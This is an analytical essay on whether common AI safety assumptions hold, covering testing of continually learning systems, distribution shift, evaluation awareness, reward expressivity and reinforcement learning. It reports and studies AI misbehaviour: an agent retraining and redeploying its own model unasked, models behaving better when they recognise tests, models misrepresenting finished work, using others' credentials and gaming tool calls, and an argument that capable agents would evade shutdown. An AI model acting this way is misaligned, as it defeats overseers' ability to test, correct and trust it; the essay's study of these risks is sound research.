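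In those experiments, people decided that the system would learn. Irregular, an AI security company, left that decision open in its September 2026 study, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. One model served both as a coding agent and as the engine of an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. The application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix this, without mentioning training. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version. It traced the fault to the model, retrained it, and replaced the copy that powered both the application and future instances of the agent.

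Retraining by the agent could also remove a refusal the model had learned, or leave sensitive information in the weights that the model could later reproduce. Agents proposed retraining less often when the application had an obvious fix, and they completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it. Still, on a machine set up like this, whether training ends before deployment depends on who can write to a file.

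### A rule for systems that keep learning

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, a provider must put a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, through a conformity assessment before selling it. This checks the system against the Act's requirements, and a later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. When a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial under Article 43(4) if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

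A firm could declare, for instance, that its screening software will retrain every month on new applications, and that its error rates for men and women will stay within stated limits. Retraining within that plan would not need a new assessment. In effect, the firm asks for approval of a range of systems rather than one.

This suits scheduled retraining like Cursor's, because engineers control the schedule and can measure each version against the limits. It suits memory less well. The customer service agent went wrong after one refund and one high rating, which no provider would have thought to list. Under the Act's definition, an unplanned change is a substantial modification only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, so somebody has to notice the effect before the rule can be applied. Article 15 separately requires providers to reduce the risk that a learning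 system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation.

### Testing every version

Krakovna's claim that the train/test regime is easy to generalise from holds up better for safety methods than for the evidence that they work. Testing before release carried over to a five-hour cycle at Cursor, and a short reminder helped an agent with memory. But the reminder restored only 12.5 of the 45 points lost in refusals, or about 28 per cent, and the workflow repair restored about 24 per cent. More thorough versions of these quick first attempts might do better. Test results are harder to carry over because they describe the system as it was when it was tested.

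The best reply to the concern that models may keep learning after deployment is to freeze and test each new version before releasing it, and to go back to the previous one if something goes wrong. Some products already support this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers return to an earlier version. Irregular recommended controls on whether an agent may modify a model at all, and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

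The approach is sound, but the risk of missing a dangerous change grows with the number of versions. A release every five hours comes to about 1,750 a year. Suppose the tests miss a dangerous change in one release out of 1,000, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one miss in a year is then 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰, or about 83 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for a developer that releases four versions. Small updates are probably safer than large ones, which would narrow the gap.

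Each test must also be large enough to detect a small change. A developer needs to try about 2,300 harmful requests on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that refusals have dropped from 99 to 98 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Software can do that in five hours. Human experts who spend weeks looking for unexpected failures cannot keep up, and their work is the hardest part of safety testing to automate.

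Gradual and sudden drift also call for different precautions. If the refusal rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point with every release, no comparison with the previous release will look alarming, but after 100 releases, or about three weeks, it will have fallen by ten points. Developers also need to compare each release with a fixed early version. This helps with a sudden collapse only if they test often, since the customer service agent would have passed at round 50. Memory adds more work because each customer's agent has different notes, which the developer may have no right to read. Going back to an earlier version also discards anything useful the agent has learned since.

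### Reliance and likelihood in December 2026

Safety research relies heavily on the assumption that training ends before deployment, and 8 out of 10 seems a fair score for that reliance. Shao and colleagues observed that most studies of LLM safety still test a static snapshot, and Google DeepMind, in its 2025 safety plan, deferred the problem of goals that drift as a system edits itself. The score is not higher because repeated testing can keep much of the research valid, though it takes extra work.

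If the assumption requires only that the weights stay fixed between one tested release and the next, it still held for the leading laboratories' main models in December 2026. But if the whole system must stay fixed, including its notes and tools, the assumption has already failed for agents with lasting memory, and a score of 2 for how likely it is to hold would be too high.

Researchers disagree about how long that will last. Transformer reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. Others think continual learning may be unnecessary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out their case in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. An employee may need six months to become useful, but a model that could take in six months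 of experience as text would not need to store the lessons in its weights. Its behaviour could still change while its weights stayed fixed, as it did for the coding agent that lost almost half its refusals through text alone.

A reasonable estimate is an even chance that the most widely used systems at the end of 2028 will still have weights that stay fixed between tested releases. That estimate should fall sharply if a leading laboratory starts selling a model whose weights diverge from customer to customer, because testing one copy would then reveal little about the others.

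## Test data that resemble the real world

A system whose weights never change can pass every test and still fail in use, because the situations it encounters may differ from those in the tests. Safety researchers usually assume that the data are IID (drawn independently from the same distribution) and stationary (that distribution doesn't change over time), which lets them use test results to predict how the system will perform in use.

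Suppose a system meets situations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, in that order. They are IID if the probability of the sequence is P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ), with the same distribution P in every term. Stationarity is weaker, requiring only that sequences of a given length have the same joint distribution whenever they begin. For example, messes in an office could be stationary but not independent if every party leaves crumbs in several rooms and parties are equally common every year.

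### What 3,000 passed tests prove

Suppose the cleaning robot cleans 3,000 randomly chosen rooms and breaks nothing. If its true chance of breaking something in any one room is *p*, the probability of *n* rooms without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p*, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

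Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 3,000 rooms the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the true accident rate were higher, the robot would get through 3,000 rooms without an accident less than one time in twenty. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the robot works, which makes it attractive for neural networks that nobody can fully inspect.

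Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used the same arithmetic at OpenAI. A failure that occurs in 0.003 per cent of conversations has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. Rates that low can still matter, since a product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce 3,000 such failures.

Independence matters as much as the number of tests. If the robot cleaned 100 rooms 30 times each, rather than 3,000 different rooms, and did the same thing on every visit to a given room, the evidence amounts to 100 tests and the limit rises to 3 per cent. A developer who makes thousands of test prompts by rewording a few dozen has the same problem.

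The limit also depends on where the tests come from. Let f(x) be the chance that the robot fails in situation x, T(x) the frequency of x in the tests, and D(x) its frequency in deployment. The failure rate is Σ T(x) f(x) in the tests and Σ D(x) f(x) in deployment, and testing puts a limit only on the first. If no test room had a fish tank, the robot could knock over every tank it meets in deployment without affecting the test failure rate. If 5 per cent of real rooms have a tank, the failure rate in deployment could be 5.1 per cent, about fifty times the limit, and another million tests in the old rooms would not reveal the problem.

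Part of the result still holds if we know something about how the two distributions differ. If no situation is more than *c* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *c* times the rate in the tests, so *c* = 10 gives a limit of 1 per cent. Choosing *c* requires knowledge of the offices, because the 3,000 results contain no information about it.

### When the world differs from the tests

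In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a landlord installs glass walls that the robot has never seen. In concept shift, the right response to the same input changes. If the office starts recycling, the robot should now keep a crumpled sheet that it was previously right to throw away. Either kind of shift can raise f(x) where nobody has measured it, and a goal that fitted the training rooms may generalise wrongly to the new ones.

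Sheahan and Carroll measured how much such changes matter for chatbots. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with older ChatGPT models from April 2023 to May 2024. Five recent OpenAI models each wrote new final replies, and another model graded these for 19 kinds of failure. For the three newest models, the failure rates were within a factor of about three, on average, of those in recent private use. Across all five models, 95 per cent of these rates were within a factor of 11. That is fairly close, given that the prompts were two to three years old and the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude.

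The prediction errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which those failures arise.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had argued in 2019 that research is badly placed to notice such problems. In *False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety*, Krueger pointed out that everyone knows the IID assumption is false, but researchers can enforce it very easily. They collect a fixed dataset and split it at random into training and test examples, so both parts come from the same distribution. Such an experiment cannot show what happens when the assumption fails. Krueger wanted safety researchers to build settings in which such assumptions can fail, and to study how people enforce them, since nobody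 fully understands how enforcement breaks down.

Researchers can only build violations they have already imagined, so this would not catch everything. But it works well for one important violation, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs.

### When a system changes its own inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built settings of this kind for *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their main example was a news recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning users' tastes, or by changing the users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be harmless or even desirable. For example, a good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

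A learner could benefit from changing the inputs it receives but never learn to do so, for instance because its algorithm optimizes only for the current step. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive hidden. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal it, even with the same reward and measure of error.

They designed two simple tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the smallest expected error. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly zero at the next step, and therefore easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes the high prediction, accepting extra error now in return for an easier task later.

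The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because cooperating shows that it has learned to influence its future rewards.

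Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests. A learner that had invested in an easier future was performing better when the learners were compared, so the procedure copied it. Even without selection among learners, Q-learning, a standard RL method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five.

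To fix this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefit of its actions went to another learner. This "context swapping" brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, although with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative.

Context swapping did not work well in their third setting, a simulated news site. There, showing readers an article raises their interest in its topic, and readers who like the top article are more likely to come back. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but readers' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

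The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't estimate how much real recommenders change their readers. It does show that developers can make drift worse just by choosing a stronger training method. The extra drift appeared only in learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so a weak prototype could look harmless in testing. Retraining a product on its users' reactions, as Cursor does with its coding model, may create a similar incentive.

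### Preferences that a system can change

When a system changes what people want, it becomes unclear what counts as a failure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to describe such changes. In the ordinary version, the same reward function scores every step, but in the extended version the reward function R_θ depends on θ, the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the surroundings.

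Their example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, ten steps of conspiracy theories add up to −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Over any period longer than two steps, the policy with the highest score is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. Recommenders that use RL to maximise clicks score outcomes in roughly this way, since a click records what someone wants at that moment.

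The system could instead judge every step by Bob's initial preferences. It would then leave the natural Bob alone, but if he arrived as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot with the same fault. It learns a patient's wishes at the start, then keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the patient might otherwise have come to question.

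Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count. Each either rewarded influence that people would object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal choice. The problem can't be settled by mathematics alone, because the same numbers can describe objectionable influence in one story and influence that most readers would welcome in another. They were still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI system, unlike a friend, can learn from millions of conversations which changes in a person increase its reward.

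### Models that recognise tests

Even tests that closely match real tasks still differ from them if the model can tell the two apart. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic has said that such suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

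Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. A developer who doesn't know which tests the model recognised cannot work out the higher limit.

The usual worry is that models behave better when they think they are being tested, and a quick, tentative experiment supports this. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line to the prompt identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

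Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, found a gap in the other direction when they compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This may be partly because the models sometimes misunderstood what the test measured. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8 per cent when they thought it measured resistance to planted malicious instructions, perhaps because the warning then looked like a trick.

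The tests were matched to real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. So the test was useful for ranking models even though its failure rates were wrong.

Since the error can go either way, developers cannot correct for it by assuming the worst about every good score and need to measure it for each model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had not done this for Mythos 5.2. The company's audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Models can also mistake real people for simulated ones, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly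 and colleagues, 2026) found in examining a model's attempted attack on outsiders during a security test.

### Wider tests, real conversations and monitoring

Developers can cover more real situations by widening their tests, for example by adding rooms with fish tanks and glass walls. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Deliberately difficult tests like these can show that a fault exists, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

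Developers can estimate how often a model will fail after release by sampling their tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an OpenAI model already in use, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The next model then wrote the reply, and the researchers used its failure rate to forecast its failure rate after release. They checked the forecasts against several GPT-5 releases. Among failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

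The method was no better overall than forecasting no change, partly because many failure rates barely changed between releases. Its largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a superficial web search as if the search tool were a calculator. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the source of the errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained, so differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded, must have caused them. Changes in what users asked mattered much less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Stationarity therefore held up fairly well over the months between releases, at least for ordinary ChatGPT conversations,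 since the study excluded business customers and Codex.

Agents are harder to test this way because someone has to simulate their tools' responses, and inconsistent responses can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Logs of past use also contain only what people asked of the previous model. If a robot gains an arm, for example, its owners will make new kinds of requests that aren't in the old logs.

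Monitoring can catch some of this once the system is in use. Software can compare inputs with the test data and raise an alarm when they diverge, which would pick up glass walls and new kinds of request. It would not detect that the office had started recycling, because the paper looks the same as before. Somebody has to check whether the robot handled it correctly. OpenAI warns that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. To detect shift that a recommender itself causes, a company could give a small random group of users a version that does not learn, then compare changes in their interests with changes in everyone else's. Monitoring after release does not help if a failure is irreversible the first time it happens.

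### How far the assumptions hold

Krakovna and Leike listed stationarity among the simplifications that seem easy to drop. As with the train/test regime, their view is more convincing for designing a safety method than for showing that it works, because a failure rate measured before release predicts the rate after release only if the tests resemble real use. A reliance score of 7 out of 10 seems fair.

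Read strictly, both assumptions are already false for practically every widely used AI product, and their likelihood of holding rates no more than 1 out of 10. It is more useful to judge a looser version, that tests sampled from recent use will predict the rates of common failures after the next release to within a factor of five. This has perhaps an 80 per cent chance of holding for a typical chatbot release up to the end of 2028. For agents that work with tools for hours, 40 per cent seems more realistic, because their environments are harder to copy and newer models are better at detecting the copies.

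These estimates do not cover rare disasters. To rule out a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million independent tests without a failure, even if the tests matched real use perfectly.

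## Reward signals and Markov decision processes

Krakovna and Leike were far more confident in reinforcement learning (RL) than in the Markov decision process (MDP), which they regarded as convenient for building prototypes. Theorists have since worked out which goals the reward in an MDP can express, and the history of language models provides evidence on whether the confidence in RL was justified.

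### The formal model

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write an MDP as six parts, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, such as "robot in the kitchen, spill by the sink, vase on the shelf".
- A is the set of actions.
- τ gives the probability of each next state, for a given state and action.
- μ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- R gives a single number, R(s, a), for taking action a in state s.
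- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the system earns the return

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

and RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π). A reward that depends only on the present state and action, as R does here, is called a Markov reward.

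Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If that is true, developers can in principle turn any goal into a reward, though they still have to find the right one. Otherwise, some of what they intend will be lost however carefully they write the reward.

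### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple goals that no Markov reward can express, including one with only two states and two actions. Suppose the cleaning robot alternates between the kitchen and the washroom whatever it does, and uses either a red or a blue cloth in each. Its owner wants different cloths in the two rooms to avoid spreading germs, but does not care which goes where.

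If the robot starts in the kitchen and always uses cloth x there and cloth y in the washroom, its return is

J(x, y) = [R(kitchen, x) + γR(washroom, y)] / (1 − γ²)

For red–blue to beat red–red, blue must earn more than red in the washroom, but for blue–red to beat blue–blue, red must earn more than blue there. These conditions contradict each other, so no Markov reward makes exactly the two hygienic policies best.

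The owner could settle for one arrangement and give a point for using the red cloth in the kitchen and a point for using the blue cloth in the washroom. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any single policy best, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the present state. But this reward ranks using blue in the kitchen and red in the washroom, which is also hygienic, below using the red cloth everywhere. Such errors matter because training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the developer also needs the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly.

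Adding memory to the state fixes the problem. If the state records the last cloth used as well as the room, the owner can give a point whenever the robot switches cloths, and the best policies are exactly the two hygienic ones. This increases the number of states from two to five: one for each combination of room and last cloth, plus the start, when no cloth has been used.

That adds little for the robot to learn, but the amount grows quickly with the length of the memory. A robot that remembers its last 20 choices has 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of each room to learn about. Abel and colleagues gave this growth as one reason for not letting rewards depend on the whole history. A designer can often make the memory much smaller by keeping only what the goal depends on. If the goal is to use both cloths equally, for example, the robot needs only a running count. But the designer then has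 to know before training which parts of the past matter.

To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets are not much like human goals, so the experiment does not show how often a developer would run into the problem.

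Another of their results is that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. A reward that is exactly right in the mock office may therefore rank policies wrongly after deployment in a customer's building, even if the owner wants the same thing there.

### What memory can and cannot repair

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and proved that a Markov reward with a suitable discount exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from the classical theory of rational choice:

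- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third one does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

Their fifth condition concerns time. Putting the same first step t in front of two futures, A and B, may weaken the preference between them but not reverse it. If u measures how good a history is, then

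u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The cloth rule breaks this condition, because the owner prefers blue in the washroom after red in the kitchen, and red after blue. The left side changes sign with the first step, and the right side cannot.

Markov rewards also fail to capture aversion to risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that prefers a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They proved that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories identically, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. A developer therefore cannot make a robot cautious by replacing its reward with another Markov reward that flattens large gains. This is because a cautious agent's choice depends on how much it has already earned. Storing the running total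 in the state solves the problem, just as storing the last cloth did.

Memory does not help when the goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose a robot's owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, with at most one breakage a day on average. Plan A cleans five rooms and breaks one thing. Plan B cleans nine and breaks two, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or does nothing. Plan B then averages 4.5 rooms and one breakage, which is within the limit, while Plan A averages only 2.5 rooms, so the owner prefers B. This violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues showed with a similar case. A record of the past can't fix this, because the limit applies to the average over all possible days, and a single history contains only one of them. Developers usually substitute a fixed penalty for each breakage, but the right size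 depends on the building.

Many safety requirements have this form, as do rules that put one goal strictly ahead of another. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, so it cannot express "safety first, then speed" or a demand that the robot make its lowest score across several measures as high as possible. They also considered instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". A developer can write a reward for this in any one environment by listing the states that allow a return, but no single reward works in every environment. Research on side effects, to which Krakovna has contributed, often deals with instructions of this kind.

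The theorems limit what a single Markov reward can express, but RL as a whole is more flexible, and specialized algorithms already exist for some problems of all three kinds. Skalse and Abate left open how badly a system could behave if its developers approximated such a goal with an ordinary reward. That question matters more for safety, because an approximation with only small, harmless errors would not be a concern.

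### From prediction back to reinforcement

Confidence in RL was easy to understand in 2018. RL had produced champion-level play at backgammon, Go and poker, and had been useful for cooling data centres (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*). Most of these successes came in simulators with a clear score, but the field then turned to a method that needed neither a simulator nor a score.

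According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from 2018 to 2023 developers trained language models mainly to predict the next token in existing text. OpenAI increased this pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Pretraining is not RL in any ordinary sense, because the model's predictions don't affect what it reads next. If prediction alone had led to general AI, Krakovna and Leike would have been wrong about RL.

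RL returned as a final stage of training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes the recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in March 2022. Developers fine-tune the model on answers written by people, train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then use RL to train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This method, called RL from human feedback, made a 2018 safety proposal part of how companies build chatbots. It closely resembles the plan in that proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which also began by learning a reward function from feedback.

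From 2024, developers applied RL to tasks that software can check, such as maths problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek produced R1's first reasoning behaviour by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without worked examples from people. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from work done after pretraining.

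Lambert also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their computing power. In that estimate, which includes forecasts for the later quarters, pretraining falls from 67 per cent of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, while RL and other post-training rise from 5 to 55 per cent. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports the same trend at Scale AI, which makes training data. The company said that RL accounted for more than half of its training work, up from less than a quarter six months earlier.

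A training stage that uses a large share of the computing power does not necessarily contribute an equal share of the model's ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on OpenAI's figures, finds little progress in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 but a great deal since GPT-5.3. RL also has practical limits. Patel argues that a task must be easy to repeat as well as easy to check. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same coding problem, each with its own copy of the software, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that there are few data on how RL improves with scale, though its efficiency has probably risen substantially since o1 and o3.

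By late 2026, the 2018 confidence in RL looks justified, after about five years in which it looked doubtful. But the RL that succeeded starts from a model already trained on a large part of what people have written, and neither Gauthier's list nor the ratings accounted for that starting point.

### A language model as an MDP

A language model under RL fits the formal definition surprisingly well.

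| Part of the MDP | Cleaning robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions of the robot, the spill and the vase | All the text so far, including the request and any results from tools |
| Action | A movement or a stroke of the mop | The next token |
| Transition | The physics of the room | Add the token to the text; after a call to a tool, add the tool's output |
| Reward | Points for a clean room | Usually zero until the end, then a score from a learned reward model or an automatic check |
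| Discount | Below 1 | Usually 1, so that a long answer loses nothing by its length |

Because the state contains the whole text, the memory repair is built in. Suppose a user wants consistent spelling, either British or American. As in the cloth problem, a reward that scores each word separately cannot express this preference, but one that depends on the full text can. Including the whole text also makes the number of states enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so the model almost never encounters the same state twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

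The fit is worse for agents that use tools. The text may show that an agent sent an order to a shop but not that the shop has since run out of stock. Other people change files while the agent works, and many products shorten or discard old text to save space. The next observation then depends on things missing from the state, so strictly speaking the process is no longer Markov from the agent's point of view.

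### A definition that hardly anything could violate

The 2018 definition of RL required only an agent, an environment and some sort of reward. Silver and Sutton also include systems that learn by trial and error within a conversation, without any change to their weights.

On an ordinary reading, the 2018 definition of RL excludes a language model trained only to predict text, because the model doesn't act on anything. The definition could be stretched to include it by calling the text an environment, each guess an action and the guess's accuracy a reward. But then fitting a straight line to some data points would also be RL, and no outcome could have proved the raters' forecast wrong. The raters presumably meant the ordinary reading, so their forecast could have failed, but little could have counted against it. A chatbot that spent 99 per cent of its training on prediction and 1 per cent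 on human feedback would have confirmed it as fully as a Go program that learned entirely by playing itself.

Defining RL broadly enough to include evolutionary methods made the forecast that general AI will probably be RL even more likely to be right, but less useful. An evolutionary method needs only each network's total score, and does not have to divide the network's life into steps or estimate future rewards. A safety result about how an agent trades present reward against later reward may not apply to it at all, so someone who studies such trade-offs would learn little from the forecast.

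### The Era of Experience and its critics

Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, expect a much purer kind of RL to take over, in which agents learn mostly from their own experience over months or years. They argue that good human data are running out and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond the people it imitates. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

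Such agents would receive "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences in the world instead of a person's advance opinion of it. If a user asked for help with fitness, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did great damage, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward once people showed concern. They concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

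Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on RL agents of this kind, agreed with the forecast but not with the plan. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argued that each proposed signal would reward something terrible if a capable agent pursued it. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise, and one rewarded for user satisfaction could extort a good rating. Choosing flexibly among a hundred signals does not help if every combination has such a flaw.

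Byrnes also argued that the usual remedy of watching an agent, switching it off and adjusting its reward will stop working at some level of ability. An agent that plans well enough will plan to avoid being shut down, and may hide the problem until it is too late to fix.

The dispute is mainly about whether people can still make corrections when they are needed. Silver and Sutton are right that trial and error can fix many faults, as it did when Cursor's coding model learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose. But Cursor's engineers could see the trick and release a new version within hours, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to expect that people could do the same with an agent that has years of experience and an interest in keeping its reward. Byrnes's examples show that the plan is incomplete, since it includes no worked-out reward that avoids them, though they don't prove that every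 possible combination of signals is dangerous. One reader objected that developers may need to solve this kind of cheating before they can build extremely capable agents, and that the solution would then help with safety too. That is possible, but the solution might work only on tasks that developers can check.

Byrnes's point about language models matters more for the 2018 ratings. In pretraining, a model learns to write what people write in a given situation, so it picks up human habits, including decent ones, without being rewarded for them. An agent that learns only from experience might watch people queue for ice cream and learn just that queuing leads to ice cream. Friendly behaviour is therefore some evidence of good dispositions in a chatbot, but much weaker evidence in an agent that may have learned that friendliness brings reward.

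Byrnes estimated that over 90 per cent of researchers on the safety of general AI focus on language models. He made the estimate in passing, without a survey, and he works on the neglected alternative. If it is roughly right, most of the field depends on the assumption that advanced AI begins by imitating human text, which was missing from the 2018 list. The RL assumption could hold fully even if this one failed. Investors are already backing the alternative. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the profile *Era of Experience* (2026).

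### Separate scores for RL and MDPs

Safety research's reliance on RL rates about 8 out of 10. Without RL, learned reward models and much of the work on reward hacking would lose most of their purpose, but tests of finished systems and studies of their internal workings would survive. On the 2018 definition, the likelihood that the RL assumption holds is 10 out of 10, but that forecast is too easy to be useful. There is perhaps a 90 per cent chance of a stricter version, that RL will take at least a quarter of the computing power used to train the leading laboratories' best models at the end of 2028. The chance that the most capable system at that date will have learned mainly from its own experience, without first imitating human text, is closer to 10 per cent, but most current safety work is least suited to that outcome.

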